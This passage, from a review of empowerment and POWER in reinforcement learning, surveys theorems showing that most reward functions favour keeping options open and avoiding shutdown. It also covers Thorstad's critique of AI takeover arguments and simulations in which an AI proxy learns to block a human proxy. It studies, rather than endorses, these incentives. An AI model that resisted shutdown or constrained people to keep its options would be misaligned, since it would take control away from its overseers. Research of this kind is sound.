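where R is a reward function and V* is the largest discounted sum of rewards an agent can expect from state s under that function. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the present state, because the agent has no control over where it already is. The factor in front turns the rest into an average reward per step.

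Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. In a state the agent can never leave, POWER is 0.50, the average of one random number. If the agent can choose between two states and stay in the better one, POWER is 0.67, the average of the higher of two random numbers. With k states to choose from, POWER is k/(k + 1). Going from 13 choices to 26 raises POWER only from 0.93 to 0.96, while empowerment rises by one bit. POWER also depends on which reward functions go into the average. If all the reward functions favored the state the agent can never leave, that state would have the highest POWER.

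Turner and colleagues used POWER to study agents that pursue ordinary goals. They proved that in many environments, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. The proof relies on symmetry. Suppose an agent can go left to one place where it must stay forever, or right to a junction where it can choose between two such places. It maximizes its long-run average reward, so the steps on the way hardly matter.

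Three different rewards can be assigned to the three places in six ways. The highest reward is on the left in two of them and on the right in four, so going right is optimal in four of the six. This is still true if going left means that someone switches the agent off. Staying on is then optimal more often, even if the agent has no wish to survive, because its best outcome is more often one it can reach while running.

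The proof defines "most reward functions" by taking a reward function, shuffling its rewards among the states, and counting how often each action is optimal. At other discount rates, the timing of rewards also matters, so Turner and colleagues use environments in which the larger set of options contains a copy of the smaller one.

An agent with an ordinary goal keeps its options open only as long as they help it reach that goal. After turning right, it goes to the better of the two places and stays there, even though this leaves it no further choices. An agent that maximizes potential empowerment would wait at the junction if it could. An agent with an ordinary goal might also take a key because many goals lie behind the door, but it would then go through and might never come back. Turner and colleagues' theorem therefore does not predict that such an agent would settle in a central place.

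Another of their results makes this even less likely. If an agent can move between two states in one step in either direction, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the POWER of the two states differs by at most 1 − γ. With γ at 0.99, walking the four steps from the corner of a five-by-five room to its center changes POWER by no more than 0.04. A farsighted agent can walk to wherever it needs to be, so its position in the room hardly affects its POWER. Irreversible steps, such as entering a trap, can change POWER much more.

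### Thorstad's objections

Turner and colleagues' theorem is now part of a debate over whether advanced AI systems would seek power over people. The debate rests on *instrumental convergence*, the idea that agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same things, such as money, as means to those goals. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) argues that this theorem and an earlier one provide little support for the fear that advanced AI systems would permanently disempower humanity.

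*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) breaks the instrumental convergence argument into three claims of increasing strength: power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals, many agents would pursue it, and they would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control. Thorstad gives the example of robbing a bank. The money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but concern for other people, fairness and the law would rule out the robbery even with no risk of getting caught. An agent with several goals can likewise find power useful and still not seek it, if seeking it would mean sacrificing other things the agent cares about.

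The theorem concerns keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. Thorstad points out that this differs from seeking power over others, and that an incentive may be weak. Thorstad also objects that the theorem assumes almost nothing about the agent's designers. Counting shuffled reward functions gives equal weight to functions no designer would choose, so it shows what could happen if designers used no judgment rather than what they are likely to build.

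Other objections concern the kind of agent in these models. Thorstad argues that an agent capable of overpowering humanity would probably think in more complex ways than a simple reinforcement learner, and might understand why doing so would be wrong. Some of the modeled threats might also have simple technical fixes.

Turner's work predates Thorstad's criticism but answers some of it. Turner and colleagues made no claim about when large-scale power-seeking by AI would become plausible, and they acknowledged that their proof covered only optimal policies, which real agents rarely have. Turner's 2022 thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, extends the theory to learned policies. This makes the models more realistic but does not show that an agent would accept great harm to others in exchange for more options.

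A defender could also reply that designers may try to choose a good reward function and fail. Thorstad accepts that this happens and discusses an agent trained to open chests with keys. In places with many keys, it collected the keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad expects such mistakes to become rarer as systems become more capable and train in more varied settings. As evidence, Thorstad reports that GPT-4o, an older language model, rejected hoarding keys when asked about it. This is weak evidence, because a model can describe the right strategy in conversation and still act differently when carrying out a task.

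Thorstad's criticism does not undermine the narrower result about options. Thorstad even cites work by Dmitri Gallow suggesting that, with few assumptions about designers, preserving options is one of the few aims many agents would share.

The objections apply differently to agents that maximize empowerment. Their designers chose options as the reward, so no one needs to show that the agents will pursue them. The agents also have no competing goals, such as concern for others, to hold them back. But a preference for doorways and the centers of rooms is still far from a drive to dominate. These agents have a reason to take options away from others only if doing so increases their own.

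## Gaining control at the expense of other agents

Empowerment measures an agent's control over its own future, not over other agents. If the agent senses only its own position, trapping a neighbor raises its empowerment only if the neighbor was blocking its movement. If it also senses the neighbor's position, pushing the neighbor around produces outcomes the agent can tell apart, so the neighbor can raise empowerment just as a movable box can.

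In 2019 Jaques and colleagues directly rewarded each agent for its causal effect on what other agents did, whether or not anyone benefited. Shah and colleagues contrast this with their 2026 experiments, in which each agent maximizes control over its own future state and the other agents count only as interference.

### Other agents as noise

Suppose two agents share a light with two switches. On each turn, each agent sets its own switch up or down, and the light comes on if the switches differ. Both agents sense only the light. If one agent always leaves its switch down, its partner fully controls the light and has one bit of empowerment. If that agent instead sets its switch at random, its partner has zero bits, because the light comes on half the time whatever the partner does.

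A busy agent takes no control away from its partner if the partner knows in advance what it will do, because the partner can then set its own switch to turn the light on or off as it wants. So the partner could regain its full bit of control by jamming the other switch or by learning to predict its setting. The two agents could also take turns, which would give each the full bit half the time.

Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Perception-Action Loops of Multiple Agents* (2012), analyzed the mathematical equivalent of this light, along with other cases in which two agents send information through one environment. They found that usually only one agent at a time can send at its maximum rate, and that doing so restricts the other. They also worked out an example in which two agents in a row of cells can each step left, step right or stay put, but cannot occupy the same cell. The table gives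 the most information, in bits, that the two agents together can put into their next positions.

| Starting position | Acting independently | Coordinating |
|---|---|---|
| Side by side | 2.50 | 2.58 |
| One empty cell between them | 2.92 | 3.00 |
| Two empty cells between them | 3.17 | 3.17 |

Two agents with three actions each can combine them in nine ways. When the agents are far enough apart, each combination has a different outcome, which gives log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. When they stand side by side, they block each other and only six outcomes remain. Coordinating adds just 0.08 bits, while moving apart adds 0.67. Capdepuy and colleagues therefore expected empowerment-maximizing agents either to coordinate or to move where they don't interfere with each other, neither of which requires one agent to restrain the other.

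In *Empowerment and State-dependent Noise* (2013), Salge, Glackin and Polani tested whether an agent would keep away from a neighbor it could not predict. Two round agents, each 30 centimeters across, moved on an open plane. They accelerated constantly and could only choose how sharply to turn, up to 45 degrees per step. The neighbor started facing the agent and, depending on the version, turned at random, went straight or stayed in place. The researchers estimated empowerment by simulating 625 four-turn sequences ten times each and comparing the agent's final positions and speeds.

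The risk of a collision lowered the agent's empowerment substantially if the neighbor moved at random, but much less if it went straight or stood still. The researchers then let a greedy agent steer from many starting points. Most of its paths ran into the neighbor that went straight, but only three ran into the one that moved at random. The collisions did no damage, so the agent had no reason to avoid them unless they made its future harder to predict. Salge and colleagues point out that the agent would have avoided all collisions if they could break its motors.

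They suggest the same effect could keep an assistant robot from getting too close to people, who are hard to predict. A robot with a better model of a person could work closer to them without losing as much empowerment. The agent in this experiment could only steer around its neighbor or bump into it, so the experiment did not test whether an agent that could lock its neighbor up would do that instead.

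### When company is an advantage

Other agents can also raise an agent's empowerment. Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Maximization of Potential Information Flow as a Universal Utility for Collective Behaviour* (2007), placed two agents on an eight-by-eight grid whose opposite edges were connected. Each agent sensed its own position and zero to six bits of information about the other's. If the agents could block each other, their empowerment rose as they sensed more about each other, but if they could pass through each other, the extra information didn't affect it. The amounts were tiny, below 0.02 bits, partly because the sensors were noisy and the measure assumed that an agent would use the same mix of actions wherever it was.

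The researchers then populated a grid with agents that moved at random and sensed only how crowded their surroundings were. Empowerment peaked at an intermediate density, because an agent with no others nearby sensed the same thing wherever it went, and an agent in a dense crowd could not move.

In the last experiment, 1,000 agents on a 100-by-100 grid sought empowerment. Each sensed only the number of agents in the seven-by-seven square around it, and moved to reach counts previously associated with high empowerment. The simulation updated those empowerment values after every million moves. Around the 60th update, the agents began to gather in dense clusters, some surrounded by a ring of other agents. The clusters later dissolved and different structures formed. The agents had a reason to seek one another out, because an agent that drove its neighbors away would have had nothing to sense.

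### The linked pendulums

Shah and colleagues studied two pendulums side by side, with an elastic tendon connecting their tips. Each agent controls the motor at one pendulum's hinge and senses only that pendulum's angle. As with a single pendulum, an agent has more control over the angle when its pendulum is upright, but here its motor also pulls on the other pendulum through the tendon.

The researchers approximate the effect of small pushes as linear and the noise as Gaussian. With a single angle as the sensor, an agent's empowerment in bits is then

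E = ½ log₂ [1 + S / (N + J)]

where S is the variation in the angle that the agent's own pushes can cause, N is the sensor noise and J is the variation that comes from the other agent's pushes. If S is 15, N is 1 and J is 0, the agent has 2 bits. If the other agent adds 4 units of variation, the agent has 1 bit.

J depends on what the other agent might do, so the calculation needs a distribution of possible pushes for each agent. It finds the best distribution for one agent while holding the other's fixed, does the same for the other agent, and repeats until neither distribution changes. The result is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither agent could increase its empowerment by changing only its own distribution.

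Each agent then chooses the real push that most increases its empowerment in the next state, assuming for this step that the other agent does not push. The other agent's possible pushes therefore lower a state's score, but the agent does not predict how the other will respond to its move.

Shah and colleagues varied the maximum torque of both motors and used a horizon of 1.3 seconds. They counted a pendulum as upright if it was within one radian, about 57 degrees, of vertical. When one agent was much stronger, it tended to swing up and stay upright while the tendon constrained the weaker one. When the agents had similar strength, both could be upright at the same time. Both then had high empowerment, though usually less than a dominant agent that was upright alone. No agent with a maximum torque below about 0.5 got upright while both were maximizing their own empowerment.

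The dominant agent's higher empowerment could have two causes. Its pushes have larger effects when it is upright, which increases S, and constraining the weaker pendulum might also reduce J. If constraining the weaker pendulum does reduce J, the stronger agent gains from the confinement itself; otherwise, the confinement is a by-product of the stronger agent's rise. Repeating the runs with J set to zero would help separate the two effects, but Shah and colleagues do not report such a test.

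In another set of runs, the right agent maximized the left agent's empowerment, while the left agent still maximized its own. The left pendulum then got upright over a much wider range of torques, including some too weak for it to rise when each agent maximized its own empowerment. Giving the right agent a stronger motor widened the range further. A stronger partner could thus prevent an agent from rising or help it rise, depending on whose empowerment the partner maximized.

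In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) found that assistants that raised one user's empowerment lowered a bystander's in 27 to 96 percent of generated gridworlds, depending on the conditions.

### What dominance amounts to here

Shah and colleagues describe the unequal outcomes as dominance hierarchies, a term that could suggest much more than the experiment contains. One pendulum stands up, and a tendon restricts another. The agents exchange no messages, so neither can deceive the other. The stronger agent chooses every push as though the weaker one will do nothing, so it does not plan against its partner. The weaker agent cannot cut the tendon, form an alliance or bargain.

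The pendulums show that one agent can end up constraining another without having any goal that refers to the other agent. In this case, that required a physical connection and a large difference in strength. The pendulums provide almost no evidence about whether an AI system would try to seize power over people, which would take skills and opportunities that these agents lack.

### Two flocks with opposite results

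Shah and colleagues also tested 125 agents in a version of the Vicsek model, a standard simulation of flocking. Each agent moves at a constant speed and tends to turn toward the average heading of its neighbors. The researchers added a control that lets each agent speed up or slow down its turning. Each agent senses only its own heading.

An order parameter, the length of the average of all the agents' heading arrows, measured how closely the headings agreed. It is 1 if every agent moves the same way and 0 if the arrows cancel out. Without the added control, the flock quickly lined up, its order parameter approached 1, and its average empowerment fell steadily. When the agents maximized their own empowerment, the order parameter stayed near 0 and empowerment remained much higher. Starting from random headings, these agents still organized themselves, first into thin strands and then, within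 200 seconds of simulated time, into two opposing streams.

A likely explanation is that an agent moving against its neighbors resembles an upright pendulum, because the pull toward the group's heading magnifies a small turn in either direction. When an agent moves with its neighbors, the same pull cancels small turns, as gravity does for a hanging pendulum. Two opposing streams put many agents close to others moving the opposite way.

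In one experiment with 100 agents, one agent maximized its own empowerment, and the other 99 maximized that agent's empowerment instead of their own. The 99 lined up with one another while the chosen agent moved against them. Its empowerment rose, and the others lost much of their freedom to choose a direction. This happened because the designers had built the others to increase the chosen agent's empowerment, so it did not have to overpower them.

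An earlier flock, in Charlesworth and Turner's *Intrinsically motivated collective motion* (2019), behaved in almost the opposite way. Each agent had a simple eye with 40 sensors, each of which registered whether other agents filled more than half of that sensor's field of view. At each step, an agent could continue straight at one of three speeds or turn 15 degrees to either side. It simulated every sequence of four moves, counted the distinct views that followed from each possible first move, and chose the move that led to the most. It didn't count views after a collision.

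With 50 agents, the group stayed together and reached an order parameter of about 0.98. Collisions were 100 to 1,000 times rarer than in a control condition, although agents could pass through each other unharmed. With a horizon shorter than four steps, agents increasingly drifted away from the group. A simulation of 500 agents used a horizon of five steps and a version of the measure that gave partial credit for similar views.

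An agent alone on the plane would see nothing in any direction, so it gains options by staying near others. Keeping pace with them also gives it more ways to rearrange its view. In the 2026 flock, agents sensed only their own heading, which their neighbors influenced. The two experiments also differ in how agents move and how they count futures, so it is unclear how much of the contrast comes from the sensors.

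Charlesworth and Turner's agents predicted the future by assuming that all the others would keep going straight at normal speed. This assumption leaves out the noise that made Salge and colleagues' agent avoid its neighbor, and it is fairly accurate once the flock has lined up. The researchers also tried two other assumptions about how the others would move, and could adjust each one until the degree of alignment it predicted matched that of the simulated flock.

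### Competition between agents with unrelated goals

Agents can also compete over options while pursuing ordinary goals. Harris and simonsdsuo (2022) studied this in *Instrumental convergence* using POWER, a state's average value over many possible reward functions. They used a 31-cell maze on a seven-by-seven grid and drew each state's reward at random between 0 and 1. For a single agent with a discount factor γ of 0.01, POWER was highest at the junctions, where the agent had the most immediate moves. With γ at 0.99, POWER was highest near the center.

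The researchers then added a second agent. Agent H represents a human, and Agent A represents a powerful AI system that learns much faster. Agent H first learned the best policy for each of many reward functions while Agent A moved at random. The researchers froze those policies and trained Agent A to do as well as possible against them. Agent H's POWER is the average value it gets from those policies once Agent A has adapted to them.

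The two agents' reward functions were statistically independent, so neither had a goal of helping or hurting the other. Their POWER was still negatively correlated across states, which means that positions good for one agent tended to be bad for the other.

| Discount factor | Agents can share a cell | Agents cannot share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| 0.99 | −0.32 | −0.45 |

In one comparison with γ at 0.1, Agent H's POWER was 0.680 when Agent A was in a corridor and 0.653 when Agent A was at a junction with more moves available. Agent H stood in the same cell in both cases. Agent A could not block Agent H in this version because they could share a cell.

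The agents' goals are unrelated, but the agents conflict because each one's reward depends on a shared state, which consists of both agents' positions. Whenever Agent A moves, it changes the rewards that Agent H can get. The more options Agent A has, the more it can steer the state toward its own goal, which is usually not Agent H's. If each agent's reward depended only on its own cell, and the agents could share cells, neither could affect the other and the correlation would be exactly zero.

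When the agents could share cells, Agent A's POWER hardly depended on where Agent H was. Although Agent H was worse off when Agent A had many options, Agent A gained little when Agent H had few. A negative correlation alone therefore does not show that the stronger agent has a reason to restrain the weaker one.

When farsighted agents could not share a cell, Agent A's POWER was highest when Agent H was in a dead-end corridor and Agent A was close enough to block the way out. For shortsighted agents (γ = 0.1), the ban on sharing a cell made the correlation between the two agents' POWER less negative, because both had fewer immediate moves when they were next to each other. Harris and simonsdsuo noticed that the advantage of blocking the corridor appeared fairly abruptly as γ rose above about 0.9.

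Unlike the stronger pendulum, Agent A learns to exploit the other agent's behavior. But Agent H cannot adapt, which gives Agent A an advantage it might not have over a person who noticed what it was doing. The experiment also measured how valuable the blocking positions were on average, rather than training an agent to seek POWER. Under a particular reward function, Agent A would block the corridor only if that helped it earn more reward.

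Harris describes the findings as existence proofs based on anecdotal examples chosen from hundreds of experiments, not as a systematic study. In early tests, Agent H was usually easier to exploit later if Agent A had followed a fixed pattern while Agent H was learning, instead of moving at random.

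## How the choice of sensor, horizon and estimator shapes behavior

The experimenter chooses what the agent's sensor covers, how far ahead the agent looks and how it estimates its empowerment. A skeptic could say that these choices build the behavior in. An agent will unsurprisingly pick things up if differences in what it is carrying count as different outcomes.

The choice of sensor matters only among the things an agent can control, because adding something it cannot influence makes no difference to its empowerment. In *Variational Intrinsic Control*, Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016) put two randomly moving objects into a grid of four rooms. The agent could see them but not affect them, and it reached the same empowerment with and without them. In another of their worlds, the agent saw images of two digits. It could increase or decrease the value of either digit, but the picture of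 that digit was picked at random. There were 3.6 billion possible states but only 100 pairs of digits. With ten actions, the agent reached an empowerment of 6.6 bits, which corresponds to 99.5 distinguishable outcomes.

### The ant with two sensors

In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji and colleagues trained their simulated ant with two sensors. The first covered 42 variables, including the ant's joint angles and the positions of the ant and a ball. With this sensor, the ant walked to the middle of the arena and stayed there, and its skills then took it outward in different directions. With the second, which covered only the ball's two coordinates, the ant went to the ball and kicked it around.

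The two versions also differed in where the ant and ball started. In the 42-variable version, the ant started near a corner and the ball lay 1.5 meters past the center. In the other version, the ball was at the center and the ant started most of the way to it. So the ant headed for roughly the same spot both times. Placing the ball far from the center in both versions would have been a better test.

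The skills differed more clearly, but the training method rewards skills for making recognizable differences in whatever the sensor covers. If the sensor covers only the ball, a skill can earn its reward only by moving the ball.

### Counting only the inventory

An agent in Crafter receives 1,345 numbers describing its situation. Ji and colleagues let the agent use all of them to choose its actions, but measured empowerment over only the 12 that describe its inventory. They left out health, hunger and thirst because control over health includes the ability to lower it.

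If health had ten levels and the agent could reliably bring about any of them, that control alone would provide log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits, of empowerment. An agent that maximized potential empowerment would have a reason to stay healthy, because it could still reach the lower levels by getting hurt. But the skills that exercise this control would include nine that leave the agent injured.

Much of the resource gathering follows directly from restricting the sensor to the inventory. Under this restriction, an agent that carries nothing and has no materials within reach has zero empowerment, however freely it can walk around, so it has to find materials to gain any. The sensor choice explains the crafting table less directly, because the table stands on the ground and placing it uses up wood. The table increases empowerment only through the tools it makes possible, and the agent had to learn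 that.

The agents learned to dodge and kill enemies even though the sensor left out health. Ji and colleagues compare them with an agent that receives one point for every step it stays alive. That agent learned to survive but not to do the more complex crafting, so a drive to survive would not explain the other agents' crafting.

The comparison doesn't settle where the survival behavior comes from. Death ends the game, so an agent that usually receives positive reward at every step loses all later reward by dying. An agent rewarded for the amount of wood it carried would also have a reason to avoid zombies. An experiment could separate the explanations by keeping the game running after death with a player that can no longer do anything, so that dying brings zero empowerment without ending the episode.

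Salge and colleagues' 2014 block world came closer to this. A dead agent stayed in the simulation, and the sensor covered only the agent's position. Carrying a block did not in itself raise the agent's score, but agents still picked up blocks to make bridges and stairs. This is better evidence than Crafter that empowerment can lead agents to acquire things, because the blocks were valuable only for what the agent could do with them. The flying agent, which had no use for blocks, destroyed them. Salge and colleagues expected that agents would build more varied structures if the sensor also covered neighboring blocks.

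### Knowing the starting point

Sensors also affect empowerment by limiting what an agent knows about its present state. Salge and colleagues give the example of an agent that can move in four directions on an endless grid and senses its coordinates. If it knows where it starts, it can tell from its next coordinates which move it made, so it has 2 bits of empowerment. An agent with no knowledge of its starting position can't infer the move and has no empowerment, even though its body works equally well. Salge and colleagues avoided this problem by giving their agents complete knowledge of the present state.

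The experimenter does not always have to choose the sensors, since Klyubin and colleagues used empowerment to evolve them. According to Salge and colleagues, when every sensor carried a penalty set by the experimenter, some sensors reliably disappeared while others provided enough empowerment to be worth keeping.

### High estimates from tiny movements

Agents that learn skills use a classifier to estimate how much control they have, and if the classifier is very sensitive, they can score well while barely moving. Suppose a simulated ant has eight skills, and each moves it one millimeter in a different direction. If the classifier identifies the skill correctly every time, the estimate is 3 bits. It would also be 3 bits if each skill moved the ant ten meters, so the ant has no incentive to travel farther.

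*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) describes the same problem in skill learning more generally. An agent at the center of a disk can make every skill recognizable without going far by assigning each skill its own slice of the disk. A robot can make its skills recognizable just by waving its arms in patterns that are easy to tell apart.

As one of two precautions, Ji and colleagues added noise to the states that the classifier learned from, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in the ant tests. If the noise is five centimeters, the best possible guess at which of two equally likely skills was used is right about 50.4 percent of the time when the skills leave the ant a millimeter apart, and 84 percent of the time when they leave it ten centimeters apart.

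Noise does not rule out arm-waving, because a leg can easily move further than that. The second precaution was to restrict the form of the classifier:

score = z · [φ(s₊) − φ(s)] / 0.1

Here φ is a learned map that turns each state into a point, s and s₊ are an earlier and a later state, and z is the skill, given as a direction. The score is high if the point has moved a long way in the skill's direction. This encourages skills that keep moving the point in that direction, whereas an unrestricted classifier can distinguish skills by any small pattern.

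The researchers then changed one part of the method at a time, training each variant three times and the full method five times. One variant trained the gathering policy and the skills separately. Another trained the classifier only on each skill's true starting state. By default, the earlier state could come from anywhere along the path, so this variant is closer to the definition of empowerment. The last variant removed the restriction on the classifier's form.

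| Variant | Ant, 42 variables | Ant, ball only | Gripper and cubes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | Goes to the center | Goes to the ball and kicks it | Goes to the cubes |
| Policies trained separately | Ends far from the center | Ends farther from the ball | Ends far from the cubes |
| Classifier uses true starting states | Barely moves | Approaches the ball, kicks it less far | Much like the full method |
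| Unrestricted classifier | Ends far from the center | Skills barely move the ball | Reaches the cubes |

With the ball-only sensor, the full method moved the ball through 539 of the arena's 576 one-meter squares during training, while the variant with the unrestricted classifier reached 280. In the 42-variable test, the variant's empowerment estimate was higher than the full method's, but it covered less ground. A high estimate is therefore poor evidence of useful control unless someone also checks what the agent does.

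The results were reversed in Crafter, where the true-starting-state classifier worked best. With the alternative, empowerment estimates collapsed, although the agents still unlocked many achievements. Ji and colleagues used whichever version suited each environment.

They also changed the skill reward during training. For the first 30 percent of training, they left out a term that discourages exploration but is needed for a proper empowerment estimate. They phased it in over the next 50 percent and kept it for the rest. In Crafter, agents trained with the term from the start unlocked far fewer achievements because they did not explore enough to learn how to gather and make as much.

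The results are also open to doubt because the researchers judged their methods partly by whether the ant reached the center or the ball. A method chosen that way will tend to produce the expected behavior. This is a minor worry for the walk to the center, because exact calculations in small empty rooms also favor the center. Crafter is far too large for an exact calculation, so nobody knows what a perfect empowerment maximizer would do there.

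### Two older methods that failed

Ji and colleagues also tested two older estimators, VIM (from Mohamed and Rezende's 2015 paper) and LatentGCE (from *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization*). With either estimator, the ant barely moved when the sensor included all 42 variables. With the ball-only sensor, the ant trained with VIM again stayed largely still. The ant trained with LatentGCE sometimes reached the ball, but then kicked it into a corner of the arena, where empowerment should be low because the walls leave few directions to move it.

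VIM's estimates were unstable and began extremely high. Bad estimates led to bad choices of action sequences, which produced bad data for the next estimates. LatentGCE approximates the world with a simpler model and needs examples of many action sequences in the places where empowerment is high, which an ant cannot collect if it never gets there.

Neither method had complete public code, so Ji and colleagues wrote their own versions, using sequences of 30 actions for VIM and 100 for LatentGCE. They tested both versions on a pendulum and on a ball in a box. LatentGCE correctly identified the upright position and the center of the box as the best states, and VIM did not, which matched earlier results. A simple programming error is therefore unlikely to explain LatentGCE's failure with the ant, though better settings might have helped.

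### Futures that are easy to find

Random sampling led the agents in the 2014 block world to favor places whose options are easy to find. The number of samples can even decide which of two places an agent prefers. Salge and colleagues compared several cases with ten reachable outcomes, all with a true empowerment of 3.32 bits. One is the case described earlier, with one outcome at 91 percent and nine at 1 percent. In another, the probabilities are a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on, ending with two outcomes at 1/512. Their approximation gives the number of outcomes an agent should expect to find:

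| Random sequences tried | One common outcome, nine rare ones | Each outcome half as likely as the last |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3.3 | 5.3 |
| 300 | 9.6 | 8.5 |

The agent would prefer the second place with 30 samples and the first with 300, even though neither place has changed.

Sampling also shortens the horizon in practice. Four of the twelve actions in the block world move the agent sideways, so a random sequence of 15 actions contains five such moves on average. On open ground, the agent typically ends up about two cells from where it started. A cell 15 steps away in a straight line is within the horizon, but only one sequence in 15 quadrillion leads there, so the agent would not detect if lava cut off that cell. Salge and colleagues consider this an advantage, because the agent reacts more to changes close by.

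### How far ahead the agent looks

If the horizon is too short, the agent can miss an option completely. Belikov gives the example of a device with two buttons. Its display reads 0 until the agent has pressed twice, then reads 1 if the two presses were different and 0 if they were the same. Over two steps, the agent can control the display, so it has one bit of empowerment. An agent that looks only one step ahead and doesn't remember its first press has none, and it would find no empowerment in a combination lock either.

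Several of the experiments described earlier varied how far ahead the agent looked:

| Experiment | Looking less far ahead | Looking further ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Divided grid (Ji and colleagues) | Empowerment highest at a central opening, or in the middle of each half if the opening is in a corner | Highest at the opening in both grids |
| Pac-Man (Anthony and colleagues) | Player ignores the ghosts | Player flees and survives longer |
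| Sokoban (Anthony and colleagues) | Player pushes the box | Player waits beside the untouched box |
| Flock (Charlesworth and Turner) | Agents drift away from the group | Group stays together |

The first row comes from Ji and colleagues' maps of empowerment in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, and the other rows describe what agents did. In Pac-Man and Sokoban, the settings differed only in how many steps were considered after the end of the plan.

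A longer horizon can eliminate the incentive for a behavior. In the six-cell example, a long enough horizon removed the agent's reason to pick up the key.

Many of the newer results come from experiments that used only one horizon. Shah and colleagues kept the horizon at 1.3 seconds in their test with linked pendulums and list varying it as future work. In Crafter, Ji and colleagues used a γ of 0.95, so states more than 100 steps away make up only about 0.6 percent of what the estimate covers. A nearby enemy can therefore affect the estimate much more than a danger that takes hundreds of steps to develop. It is unclear whether agents with a longer horizon would build more houses or fewer.

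### Switches with many settings

A pointless gadget may give an empowerment-maximizing agent more controllable outcomes than the rest of its world. In *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction*, Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025) explain that a dimmer dial gives more empowerment than an ordinary light switch because it offers many levels of brightness. A dial that set the brightness at random would give less than the switch, because the person turning it could not control the result.

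Suppose an open field contains a dial with 1,024 settings, and an agent next to it can turn it to any setting in one step. The sensor covers the dial and the agent's position, and the horizon is one step. At the dial, the agent has just over 10 bits of empowerment. Elsewhere it can only stay put or move to one of four cells, which gives it 2.32 bits. An agent that maximizes potential empowerment would stand beside the dial and might never touch it, while an agent rewarded for the control it exerts would keep turning it.

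Belikov compares this to people getting hooked on video games and calls it "camping on a toy." The argument is sound, but Belikov reports no experiment in which an agent does it. In the proposed test, researchers would put a controllable toy in a world of predators and prey and record how much time the agents spend on it.

The closest observed cases are somewhat different. Ji and colleagues' ant learned tiny recognizable movements when the classifier was too sensitive, so it fixated on its own body rather than on an object. The ant that counted only the ball stayed with a ball it had no use for, but the researchers had given it nothing else to count. When all 42 variables counted, including the ball's position, the ant settled in the center. The ball was only 1.5 meters from the center, so this is weak evidence that the ant could leave the ball alone.

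To counter the agent's fixation on the toy, Belikov suggests making energy scarce. Every action would use energy, and an agent low on energy would move unreliably, which would lower its empowerment. It would have to leave the toy to find food. This would interrupt the fixation but not remove its cause, since the agent could go straight back after eating.

Other agents might also drive the agent away from the toy by competing for it or making the outcomes less predictable. But the agents could agree on who gets which toy, or act as toys themselves by responding predictably to each other. If one agent can send any of 16 messages and its partner gives a different, predictable reply to each, every exchange gives the sender 4 bits of empowerment, even if the messages mean nothing.

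### Behaviors that recur

Some behaviors appear under very different settings. Avoiding death is the clearest case, because a dead agent's actions have no effect, so its empowerment is zero whatever the sensor covers and however far ahead it looks. Most other changes affect only some sensors. For example, a wall limits the positions an agent can reach but may leave its inventory unchanged.

| Behavior | Where it appeared | What prevents it, or should |
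|---|---|---|
| Avoiding death | Sensors covering position, a whole game board, images or inventory, with several estimators | A horizon too short to reveal the danger, or a reset to a better place after death |
| Balancing upright | Several physical tasks and estimators | Badly chosen noise, or an unstable estimator |
| Moving away from walls | Position sensors, and the ant with 42 variables | A sensor that covers only objects, or a horizon long enough to reach everything |
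| Taking or approaching objects | Position sensors when the objects helped with movement, and sensors that covered the objects | Objects that make no difference to the sensor |
| Preferring doorways | Position sensors with longer horizons | A short horizon |
| Moving in the same direction as others | Agents that counted distinct views | Agents that counted only their own heading formed opposing streams |

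The last row also reflects differences in how the agents moved and counted possible futures, but Shah and colleagues stress that the choice of sensor matters.

Agents avoid death across experiments partly because this behavior follows from the definition of empowerment. The experiments also show that quite different estimators, including crude ones, can detect danger in time for the agent to act on it. The experimenter still has some influence on this behavior through programming what happens after a death.

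## Whether one drive produces both caution and acquisition

Part of empowerment's appeal is that it could explain motives that look unrelated. Aubret and colleagues connect it to an animal's drive to dominate its pack, a person's wish for money or strength, the need to keep blood sugar high and the fear of getting hurt. Each of these protects or widens what an individual can do. For the agents in the experiments, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

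1. The agent ranks states by how many futures it can bring about and tell apart.
2. Death and other traps lower a state's rank.
3. Keys, tools and central places raise it.
4. So a single objective makes the agent both cautious and acquisitive.

The first premise is strictly true only of agents that calculate empowerment exactly. A learning agent ranks states by estimated empowerment, and the estimate can be wrong. It can also have a reason to survive apart from empowerment if the episode ends when it dies.

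The second premise holds only if the designer gives dead agents zero empowerment and the horizon is long enough to include the danger. It also doesn't cover every irreversible step, since an agent will jump off a ledge it can't climb back up if the floor below gives it more places to go. The third premise fails if the object doesn't affect what the agent's sensor reads, or if the agent could fetch the object later and still get everywhere within its horizon.

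When these conditions hold, one agent can show both behaviors. In the 2014 block world, the controller that fled spreading lava also picked up earth to bridge a lava stream, with the same sensor and horizon. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues, 2022) tested an empowerment agent in four rooms with food in the corners. The agent used energy at every step and died if it ran out. With a horizon of five steps, it stayed in the middle of a room while it had plenty of energy, went to the food when its energy ran low, and then returned.

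If caution means protecting one's options and acquisition means enlarging them, an agent that maximizes its options will do both by definition. But the definition also fixes how much danger the agent will accept for a given gain, and that can be tested. If the agent instead had separate rewards for staying alive and for collecting things, its designer could set them at any ratio.

Another objection is that ordinary goals also lead to both behaviors. An agent with a reward waiting behind a locked door will take the key and try not to die on the way. Turner and colleagues' theorems extend this to many reward functions, and *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) likewise argues that having more options helps an AI system pursue its goals. The objection doesn't refute the argument, which is only that empowerment is enough to produce both behaviors. But it does mean that seeing an agent avoid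 pits and pick up keys isn't enough to infer an empowerment drive.

### How much danger a gain is worth

Caution and acquisition conflict when the agent has to risk its life to gain options. Suppose it has n options now and could have m, but the attempt kills it with probability p. If death is worth zero and the agent maximizes its expected empowerment, it makes the attempt when

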